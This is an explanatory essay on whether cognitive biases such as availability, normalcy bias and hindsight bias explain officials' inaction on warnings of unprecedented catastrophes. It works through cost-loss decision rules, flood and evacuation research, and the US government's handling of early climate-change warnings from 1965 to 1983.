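# Cognitive biases in official responses to unprecedented catastrophic risks

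## Bias, reasonable doubt and the officials who receive warnings

Governments regularly receive warnings of disaster, most of them about familiar events such as floods, droughts and bank failures. Fewer warnings concern unprecedented risks, which are possible catastrophes of a kind or size that nobody now in office has experienced. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all issued such warnings. The officials who received them and could act on them (elected politicians, ministers and civil servants) have often done little. A common explanation from psychology attributes their inaction to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. Rival explanations are that the officials had good reasons to doubt the warnings, or had interests and incentives that favoured waiting.

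An official warned of an unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier case to consult, experts disagree about the odds, and often the only firm number is the cost of the precaution. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 109 papers on such risks, concludes that historical frequency is often an unreliable guide to how likely they are. It adds that organisations may accept that an extreme event is possible and still put their limited money into milder scenarios that they think are more likely. That choice could be a mistake or a sensible use of a small budget, and an observer who sees only the decision cannot tell which.

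### Heuristics, biases and the need for a standard

Much of the modern study of bias goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate probabilities with heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work but sometimes mislead in a predictable direction. They compared these shortcuts to the way people judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks. Sharpness is a fair guide because distant objects look blurrier, but relying on it makes objects seem too far away in poor visibility and too near in very clear air.

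People using the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This bears directly on unprecedented risks, because an event that has never happened supplies no examples. After a catastrophe, vivid images make another one seem more likely. McMillan and colleagues point out that people can therefore prepare too little beforehand and overreact afterwards.

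A bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half of them believed that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first condition, but the two sets of answers were essentially the same. The experimenters could identify this as bias because they could calculate the correct ratio, which nobody can do for a catastrophe without precedent.

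The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers often report systematic error where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all. Talk of bias can also shift blame from bad incentives to people's minds. After the financial crisis of 2008, Deutsche Bank's research arm published an article blaming the crisis on 17 cognitive biases. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion for its own illegal conduct and irresponsible lending (Gigerenzer, *The rationality wars*, 2024). Gigerenzer admits that he is a party to the dispute over how rational people are in general, but one can accept his warning without taking a side in it.

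Being wrong is also different from being biased. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm, and the reviewer of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to counting truth among the norms. People who once believed that the sun goes around the earth were mistaken, but their belief fitted the evidence they had, so it would be odd to call them biased. The same is true of a minister who trusted the best available advice when that advice turned out to be wrong. Because Kelly's definition requires a systematic departure, one bad decision is not enough to show bias. Accusations of bias are also easy to make, since people see bias in others far more readily than in themselves. A scientist can accuse a sceptical minister of complacency and be accused of alarmism in return.

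### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasting offers a workable standard for decisions about warnings. *Predictability and economic value* traces it back to a 1922 work by Ångström and gives ice on the road as an example. A decision-maker can pay a cost C for protection, or pay nothing and suffer a loss L if the bad event comes. If the event has probability p, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Protection is worth buying when C is smaller than that, which is to say when

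p > C / L

Under the cost-loss rule, a forecast user should take a precaution whenever the probability of the event exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. In the example in Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs one tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $2 trillion. On average, it pays for itself if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.5% ($10 billion divided by $2 trillion). Few precautions work perfectly, and if this one only halves the risk, the threshold doubles to 1%. The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. A programme that costs $10 billion a year for 20 years costs $200 billion in all (ignoring interest), so even if it worked perfectly, it would pay for itself only if the probability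 of the catastrophe over those 20 years were above 10%.

An official who rightly acts on a 1% risk will, 99 times in 100, have spent money on a false alarm, meaning a warning that was acted on but whose predicted harm did not come. Outside observers will therefore mostly see false alarms even when officials follow the rule. An official who had good reason to put the probability at 0.2% and declined to spend the $10 billion made no error by this standard, even if the catastrophe then happened.

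The rule also gives an official a reason to ask how good the warners are. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works this out for repeated warnings. Let s be the share of occasions on which the event really comes, H the share of real events that a warning preceded, F the share of non-events that a warning preceded, and r the ratio C / L. Acting on the warnings has a lower expected loss than never acting only if

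H / F > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s]

If r = 0.005, as in the example above, and a catastrophe comes on one occasion in 1,000, the right-hand side is about 5, so the warners must be at least five times as likely to raise the alarm before a real catastrophe as when none is coming. For a catastrophe that comes on one occasion in 10,000, the figure is about 50. A doubtful official may therefore be reasoning correctly. For an unprecedented risk, however, there are no past hits from which to estimate H.

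The rule suits frost better than an unprecedented catastrophe, because Stephenson assumes a constant base rate and a run of independent events, and an unprecedented risk has neither. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen things could happen. Gigerenzer stresses that Savage meant it for what he called small worlds, in which all the possible outcomes are known. This objection is serious, but it does not excuse officials from judging the probability. A minister who refuses to name a probability and spends nothing has, in effect, treated it as lower than 0.5%. A range is often enough, because the exact figure hardly matters if every credible estimate lies above the threshold. Estimates that run from 0.01% to 10%, however, leave the question open.

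The loss is no easier to estimate. Analysts rarely cost high-impact events fully in advance, according to McMillan and colleagues, and human extinction has no price. If L is a thousand times larger, the threshold in the example drops from 0.5% to 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Anyone would probably struggle to distinguish such a probability from zero, and almost any sufficiently terrible story would pass the test. However, minimising the average loss may be the wrong goal when one bad outcome is ruinous. In a worked case from Stephenson, an event occurs one time in 30 and a precaution costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses are lowest when warnings precede 8% of non-events, but someone who wants to limit the worst losses should accept false alarms for 23% of them.

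A limited budget can also explain why officials neglect a warning. If a government has $30 billion to spend and receives ten warnings, each with a $10 billion precaution that passes the test, seven of the precautions will go unfunded however well the officials reason. They ought to rank the precautions by expected loss avoided per dollar, but this is difficult. The grids of likelihood and impact that many governments use can give a rare, very severe risk the same rating as a frequent, mild one, as McMillan and colleagues describe. Neglect of one warning is therefore poor evidence of bias. It would be better evidence if the same officials repeatedly paid for precautions against familiar risks where the return was plainly lower.

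### Where inaction can arise

The management professors Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins published a book on "predictable surprises" in 2004. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* defines these as events that take an organisation or nation by surprise although it had the information needed to anticipate them. The 2004 book has separate chapters on the cognitive, organisational and political causes of such failures, a division that is useful well beyond the cases it covers.

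Official responses to warnings can fail at three levels. The first is individual judgement, where an official misjudges the odds or the stakes. The second is the organisation's routines, which can cause a warning to be overlooked even when every individual reasons well. According to McMillan and colleagues, national risk registers, the published lists in which governments rank the dangers they face, often cover only about the next five years. A danger expected in 30 years does not fit easily into them. The third level is the political system's incentives, which include pressure from interest groups and the rewards that voters give or withhold.

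Real failures tend to mix the levels. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman classed both the airline security failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the collapse of the New Orleans levees in Hurricane Katrina as mixed cases. Asked in effect whether people fail to notice a problem or notice it and fail to act, he said the answer was "often somewhere in the middle". This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because almost any failure will show some trace of each cause.

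Three of the four explanations that recur in discussions of unprecedented risk concern personal judgement. Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect things to go on as usual and to read signs of disaster as ordinary. The idea comes from research on floods and evacuations. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds outlandish, without weighing the evidence for it. People presumably rely on it because it rules out many false claims with little effort. Scope insensitivity is concern, or willingness to pay, that barely grows with the number of lives at stake. An official with this bias would be little more worried by a warning of a billion deaths than by a warning of a million. Most of the classic studies of these tendencies tested students and residents, so separate evidence is needed to show whether officials share them.

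The fourth explanation, short electoral horizons, applies mainly to politicians. An electoral horizon is the time until the next election, within which a politician expects to be rewarded or blamed. In the earlier example of a $10 billion precaution against a $2 trillion catastrophe, suppose the catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in the next 40 years, spread evenly. The country's expected loss is $40 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. A politician who looks only at the next four years sees a chance of about 0.2% and an expected loss of $4 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. That politician may understand the risk perfectly, in which case teaching them probability would not change their decision, though voters might have good reason to complain about it.

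### Why past warnings look clearer than they were

People who call a surprise predictable are judging it afterwards, when hindsight bias makes their judgment less reliable. This bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some received no ending, while the others received one of four possible endings, presented as the true one whether it was or not. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

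In all 24 comparisons, students who had read a particular ending gave it a higher probability than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The proportional effect was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely, as unprecedented catastrophes do. Knowing the ending also changed which facts the students thought had mattered. When students were told to ignore the ending, the average shift was still 9.2 points. When Fischhoff asked another group to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered, the shift was 8.7 points. An inquiry faces a similar task when it judges what a minister should have known. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, writing on Pearl Harbor, had already observed that a signal is crystal clear after the disaster but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

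Studies of hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had been fell.

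Distorted memories of what one used to think can reduce trust in government. In *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, Herz, Kistler and colleagues (2022) asked Americans on March 15, 2020, when the country had 68 confirmed Covid-19 deaths, which restrictions they wanted. A month later, after about 28,500 more deaths, they offered the same people 25 cents for each answer they could recall correctly. On average, respondents remembered wanting stricter measures than they had chosen. The researchers randomly varied the order of the questions, which changed the size of the bias, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in hindsight bias reduced trust in government by 0.63 standard deviations. Some of the blame that officials receive for ignoring a warning therefore probably comes from critics who overestimate how much they themselves foresaw.

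Hindsight can also make events that did not happen seem less likely than they had seemed beforehand. In a related study that Fischhoff summarises, people made predictions before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to the events that did not happen. A reasonable warning that came to nothing can look foolish for the same reason. Roese and Vohs (2012) describe considering other causal explanations for what happened as a partial remedy. For an inquiry into a missed warning, that would mean asking how the episode might have ended differently, and reading the warnings that came to nothing alongside the one that came true.

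## 1945 to 1994: Flood plains, evacuation studies and the idea of normalcy bias

The idea that people prepare only for disasters they have already experienced comes largely from research on river floods. In the 1930s Gilbert White, an American geographer, reviewed flood-control proposals for the federal government and found that almost all relied on dams, levees and improved channels. His dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), argued that "flood losses are largely acts of man", because people had chosen to build where rivers overflow. White listed eight responses, including evacuation, insurance and keeping the land for uses that a flood would barely damage. *Gilbert F. White* (Kates, 2011) recounts that he wanted governments to compare the full costs and benefits of all eight.

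Robert Kates, who wrote that memoir, had been White's student. For *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), he interviewed householders and business owners in LaFollette, Tennessee, which had flooded badly in 1950, and compared the town with five others. He concluded that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to think the only losses worth worrying about were those no larger than recent floods had caused. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes his diagnosis of an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

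Precautions also lapsed. Some LaFollette businesses stocked sandbags right after the flood, then got rid of the sand and kept the bags. By the time of the interviews, they were unsure where the bags were. Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, takes this example from the dissertation and adds that Kates was nearly as critical of the experts. One engineering estimate of the once-in-1,000-years flood was about one and a half times another source's estimate of the maximum probable flood. Kates complained that engineers often stated such guesses as facts.

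Some of the inaction he recorded was probably sensible. Most people in Darlington, Wisconsin, where floods were frequent, expected more of them and had taken precautions, while people in Desert Hot Springs, California, where floods were rare, had done very little. That pattern roughly fits the cost-loss rule. The belief that no future flood will exceed the last big one is harder to defend. If the river and its surroundings stay the same, the largest flood of the next 30 years is as likely as not to exceed the largest of the past 30, since the biggest flood in any 60-year period is equally likely to fall in either half. Treating the recent maximum as a ceiling is therefore a systematic error, and this can be shown without knowing the odds of any particular flood.

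### How protection can raise the stakes

Dams and levees prevent the small floods from which people learn. Between 1936 and the 1970s, the United States spent more than $10 billion on flood-control structures, yet average annual flood losses rose steadily. In 1972, Hurricane Agnes caused more than $3 billion of flood damage in Pennsylvania, even though the state had about 66 dams. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* that partial protection gives residents a false sense of security and encourages building on the flood plain, so that the rare flood that exceeds a dam's capacity is catastrophic.

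Flood protection can increase average losses. Suppose a river does $10 million of damage once every ten years, or $1 million a year on average. A levee cuts the frequency to once a century, but new building behind it raises the damage from a flood to $200 million. The average loss is now $2 million a year, but nearly everyone who lives there sees only that floods are rarer. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, cites Burton, Kates and White as reporting in 1978 that average yearly damage rose after dams and levees were built.

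Rising national losses are weak evidence for a false sense of security, however, because a richer and more populous country has more to lose in any flood. Federal relief in that period was also generous enough to leave many people better off financially after a disaster than before it, so rebuilding on the same site could be a shrewd decision. White, Burton and Kates returned to the subject in 2001 and asked why losses worldwide were still rising although people knew so much more about hazards. They attributed much of the rise to the growth of property and population in dangerous places. Some people had chosen these places for their attractions, but more often, especially in developing countries, people lived there because they had few other ways to make a living.

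### Availability and the causes of death

Psychologists then offered availability, the reliance on whatever examples come easily to mind, as a mechanism for the pattern the geographers had described. In their 1973 paper *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the letter R appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most chose the first, because words such as "rope" are easier to recall than words such as "park", although R is more common in third place. In *Decision processes, rationality and adjustment to natural hazards*, Slovic, Kunreuther and White (1974) brought geography and psychology together and argued that policy on natural hazards would fail without a better understanding of how psychological, economic and environmental factors interact.

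The best-known application to risk is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, compared pairs of causes of death and said which was more common in the United States, and by how much. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. In a later experiment, other students estimated the number of deaths per year. The researchers told one group that motor vehicles killed 50,000 people a year and asked it to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Some of that group's average answers (geometric means, which reduce the effect of extreme guesses) were as follows.

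| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Poor information may be enough to explain this, since someone who knows only the rough middle of a range will sensibly keep their guesses close to it. The researchers also found a second pattern, which they attributed partly to availability. Compared with other causes of similar frequency, people gave higher estimates for dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and lower ones for undramatic causes such as asthma and stroke. Combs and Slovic found a similar slant in two newspapers they examined in 1979. Articles about homicide outnumbered articles about deaths from disease by about three to one, although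 disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

The second pattern has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles and found two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for most of the same causes. The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in the original data and in both later studies, but people's estimates did so only in the original data. Taken together, the data were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to the estimates as if it did. After the true frequencies, the best predictor of people's estimates was how many cases they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. This result weakens the popular claim that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk, but it fits what Kates heard in LaFollette, since nobody knows a victim of a catastrophe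 that has never happened.

In another experiment from *Facts vs. Fears*, students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures due to each. When the researchers removed three of the six main branches, the share that students assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. Officials and others who work from an official list of dangers may likewise give too little weight to whatever it omits.

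### Warnings, confirmation and normalcy bias

Sociologists who studied evacuations found that people rarely act on a first warning alone. In *Social Processes in Disaster* (1969), Thomas Drabek used interviews with 278 families caught in the Denver flood of June 1965. Many had looked for confirmation before leaving, by contacting the authorities, asking relatives or neighbours, or going to see the water themselves. Some received a second warning without seeking one. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen set out the usual steps in responding to a warning. People hear it, work out what it means, decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, and then choose what to do, checking with others along the way.

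Checking is reasonable when it is quick and informative. A family with an hour to spare loses little by spending five minutes on the phone. Checking works less well for an unprecedented risk, because neighbours and colleagues will probably be calm whether or not the danger is real. Their calm is then almost no evidence of safety, though it may still feel like confirmation. An official learns very little, for example, from consulting three equally inexperienced departments and finding none of them alarmed.

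The term "normalcy bias" is newer than these observations. Writers often trace it to *The Continuity Principle* (1994), in which the Israeli psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon argued that disaster management should preserve as much as possible of people's ordinary lives, roles and relationships. They described two mistakes that work against this aim. Normalcy bias is underestimating how likely or extensive a disruption will be, and "abnormalcy bias" is underestimating how well victims will cope. The article made recommendations for practice and did not measure how common either bias was.

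Abnormalcy bias gets far less attention than normalcy bias, though it may be just as relevant to officials. Until 1952 the US Weather Bureau issued no tornado warnings to the public, partly because some people believed warnings would cause widespread panic. Officials who believe this may take the danger seriously and still not warn the public.

Popular accounts often claim that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. The figure most likely goes back to a 1951 paper by the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, which drew on a handful of fires and floods. Tyhurst reported that about three quarters of people were stunned and bewildered during the impact, while smaller groups stayed calm or behaved in clearly inappropriate ways. The psychologist John Leach gave similar proportions in *Survival Psychology* (1994), and Ben Sherwood's popular book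 *The Survivors Club* (2009) rounded them to "10-80-10".

If that is the source, the claim is wrong, because being dazed in a burning building is different from expecting things to go on as usual. Evacuation research does not suggest a fixed percentage either. *Hurricane Evacuation Behavior* (1991), Jay Baker's review of surveys taken after 12 hurricanes, found that the proportion of residents who left varied widely and depended mainly on how dangerous their area was and what officials had told them to do. If 80% of people shared a stable tendency to carry on as usual, evacuation rates would not vary so much with instructions. The figure is even less useful for predicting how a minister with months to consider a report will behave.

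### Learning from years in which nothing happens

Later experiments on choice showed more precisely how experience misleads. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues gave students pairs of gambles. Half read the odds, while the others had to learn them by pressing computer buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making one real choice. In one problem, which resembled buying a precaution, students could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned from samples.

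The second group behaved as though the rare loss deserved less weight than its probability warranted, in large part because the students drew so few samples. The typical student drew only about 15, or roughly seven from each gamble, and an outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar therefore argued in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* (2006) that many participants had judged their samples reasonably well but were misled by them, having drawn too few and trusted them too much.

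Officials cannot run extra trials to learn how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. The chance that an official never sees it during a 30-year career is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. Officials who retired without seeing it would have had the same experience as officials who had faced no danger.

An official who starts out thinking that the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% should change their estimate only slightly after those 30 quiet years. The probability of 30 years without a catastrophe is 74% if the annual risk is 1%, and 97% if it is 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the official's confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 43%, and their average estimate of the annual risk from 0.55% to about 0.49%. An official who concludes from a quiet career that the danger was never real has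 made an error that can be calculated, unless they always had good grounds to think the risk was tiny.

The period over which people consider a risk also affects how serious it seems. *Facts vs. Fears* gives the example of seat belts. At the time, a fatal accident happened only once in about 3.5 million car trips, so not buckling up for any one trip looked harmless. But over 50 years of driving, the chance of being killed was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts. Similarly, a 1% annual risk becomes a 63% risk over a century, but an official who decides one annual budget at a time may never consider the longer period.

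### When unfamiliar hazards cause alarm

People can worry about disasters that have never happened, and unfamiliar hazards can alarm them far more than floods alarmed Kates's residents. Fear of reactor accidents was already holding up the nuclear industry before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Facts vs. Fears*, by Slovic and colleagues, reported that many opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths.

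Research on these differences became known as the psychometric approach, because it measures attitudes to hazards with rating scales. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues began it with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), in which League of Women Voters members and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and qualities such as how new, voluntary and dreaded each was. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised the work that followed. Most of the ratings reduced to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity covers those that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread was more closely linked to policy, since the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed expected annual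 deaths more closely.

These surveys recorded what the public wanted, not what officials did, but public opinion can affect official decisions. Public opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to costly delays in licensing and building American plants. This opposition also shows that people can imagine a catastrophe without an exact precedent. X-rays expose people to radiation too, yet patients do not dread them in the same way. *Facts vs. Fears* suggests that the difference lies in nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons, which had already given people an image of mass death. Similarly, when geneticists publicly raised hypothetical dangers from recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), the scariest scenarios received the most publicity, and leaders of the field soon regretted mentioning the subject.

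Availability can explain both results, but this flexibility is also a weakness. If officials ignore a new hazard, one can say that no examples came to mind, and if they overreact, one can say that vivid examples did. The explanation can be tested only if researchers first measure how easily people can picture the event. The flood and nuclear studies roughly suggest that people will underestimate a danger that looks like a larger version of something mild and familiar, and will fear one that resembles a horror they already know. Neither reaction shows how large the danger is. Slovic and colleagues warned against calling public fear of nuclear power irrational, since experts disagreed about the facts and had been wrong before.

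### Ignoring warnings after false alarms

People who have heard many warnings and seen no disaster have a reason to doubt the next warning, even without normalcy bias. In the laboratory experiments in Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), people threatened with an electric shock that never came reacted less fearfully to the next threat. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found a similar effect outside the laboratory in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in American areas with more false alarms, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But false alarms don't always have this effect. In 1996 two hurricanes threatened South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina instead, and Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that these false alarms had little influence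 on whether coastal residents planned to evacuate again.

It is reasonable to trust warnings less after false alarms, but a mistake to treat them as worthless. Suppose a resident has heard ten flood warnings, one of which came true, and then hears 20 more that do not. The share of warnings that came true has fallen from one in ten to one in 30. By the cost-loss rule, the resident should now refuse any precaution that costs more than about 3% of the loss it would prevent, but should still take cheaper ones. It may still be worth moving the car uphill, but not closing the shop for a week.

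How much false alarms should discredit warners also depends on the probability they gave. If they said each time that disaster had a 50% chance of following, the chance of 20 false alarms in a row would be about one in a million, and nobody should go on believing them. If they said 1%, the chance would be 82%, and the same record would hardly count against them. People who remember only that "they warned us and nothing happened" miss this distinction. In 1976, US officials vaccinated about 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. They had acted on a possibility, and the outcome alone could not show that they had been wrong to act.

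## 1965 to 1992: What governments did with the first climate warnings

When those vaccinations took place, US officials had been hearing about a slower danger, climate change, for more than a decade. Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off, so adding more of it to the air should warm the planet. Nobody in office had lived through a man-made change in the global climate. Many of the warnings survive in writing, so it is possible to compare what scientists told officials with what the officials did.

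### Johnson, Carter and the first warnings

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson released the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, which covered pollution of every kind, from sewage to pesticides. A panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. The panel expected the amount in the air to be about 25% above its nineteenth-century level by 2000, which turned out to be slightly too low. Using another scientist's calculations, it put the resulting warming at 0.6 to 4°C and added that these figures were probably too high. It also reported that the world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40% of the extra carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had entered the air in those years.

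Revelle's panel asked for decades of careful measurement and suggested exploring ways to cool the planet, such as spreading reflective particles over the sea for about $500 million a year. Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* notes that the wider report also proposed special taxes on polluters. Johnson asked his departments to consider the recommendations and report back to him. He did not ignore advice to cut carbon dioxide emissions, because the panel had not advised anyone to burn less fuel.

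Later accounts have made the warning sound firmer than it was. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* quotes the panel as telling Johnson that carbon dioxide would "almost certainly cause significant changes". In the original sentence, those changes are to the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The panel said only that the increase "may be sufficient" to produce measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate.

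On July 7, 1977, Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's chief science adviser, sent Carter a much more alarming memo, *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change*. Press wrote that carbon dioxide could reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the world by 0.5 to 5°C, perhaps causing large-scale crop failures. He thought the problem was urgent because the effects would become evident only after about 2000, and by then countries could not change fuels fast enough to keep the situation under control. But he also told Carter that too little was known to justify emergency limits on fossil fuels. He recommended conservation, more nuclear power and research on renewable energy. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded similarly that summer, warning of up to 6°C of warming over the next century or two and recommending further study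 (Bennett, 1977, *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup*).

A stamp on the memo shows that Carter saw it. James Schlesinger, his senior energy official, added a note that the policy implications were too uncertain to involve the president, according to a Guardian article republished by Deceleration. Carter's more immediate energy problem was the country's dependence on imported oil, which the 1973 embargo had exposed, and the main domestic alternative was coal. His adviser Stuart Eizenstat described the conflict between saving energy and producing more oil and gas at home in CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022). By 1980 the administration planned to triple coal use by 1995. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) points out that the deputy head of the Environmental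 Protection Agency (EPA) defended that policy in an article that discussed acid rain but never mentioned carbon dioxide.

### The Charney report and the case for waiting

In July 1979, at the government's request, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney spent five days reviewing the evidence. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), known as the Charney report, estimated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The more realistic computer models gave 2 to 3.5°C. Charney's group allowed for errors in the models and settled on about 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that became well known.

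Charney's group also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might notice little until a substantial change was already inevitable. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the board overseeing the study, warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." But neither he nor the group proposed a policy. JASON, a group of scientists who advised the government mainly on defence, predicted similar warming that year and advised against far-reaching action while the uncertainties were so large.

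In 1980 a committee under the economist Thomas Schelling gave the clearest argument for delay: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." This reasoning can be sound. Suppose cutting emissions costs $100 billion, warming is as likely to be serious as harmless, and scientists will know which in ten years. A government that waits pays nothing if warming proves harmless. If warming proves serious, the government pays the $100 billion then, plus the cost of any damage caused by the delay. If that damage comes to $50 billion, waiting costs $75 billion on average (half of $150 billion) and is the better choice. If it comes to $150 billion, waiting costs $125 billion on average, and the government should act at once.

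Schelling's committee was too optimistic about how much would be learned, at least on the question Charney had addressed. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range. The committee could not have known this in 1980, but it knew that the oceans might hide the warming, which should have made waiting less attractive.

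Meanwhile, in July 1979, Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. Some scientists objected, and Congress responded by ordering a large Academy study of carbon dioxide in the 1980 law that set up the programme. In 1977 Press had warned Carter of a possible catastrophe. But in April 1980, Nierenberg and colleagues report, he reacted angrily to a draft report on carbon dioxide from the White House's environmental council. He called it "a serious disservice to the public" to raise widespread concern about such speculative hazards during a national crisis over energy and inflation.

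### Two reports in the same week

The Academy published its study, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. Two days earlier the EPA had released its own report, *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, which projected warming of 2°C by the middle of the 21st century and 5°C by 2100. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Greenhouse effect' poses serious problem, EPA says* called this the government's first warning of serious consequences, although Press had privately warned Carter of them six years earlier. The two reports drew on much the same research but made different assumptions about future fuel use and the climate's response.

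| Question | EPA | National Academy |
|---|---|---|
| When would carbon dioxide double? | By 2060 | Around 2070 |
| How far would the sea rise? | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 | About 70 cm in 100 years |
| How much would a doubling warm the world? | Somewhat more than the Academy thought | Probably the lower half of 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| Should the country limit fossil fuels soon? | Only a coal and shale-oil ban would do much, and it was infeasible | No, it should do more research first |

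Officials in President Ronald Reagan's administration called the EPA report "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Gizmodo, which interviewed the report's lead author, Stephen Seidel. They pointed to the Academy's calmer report as proof. Yet the two reports gave similar advice on fuel policy. Even the EPA calculated that banning coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce the warming only from 5°C to 3.5°C, and it recommended research on adapting to a warmer climate.

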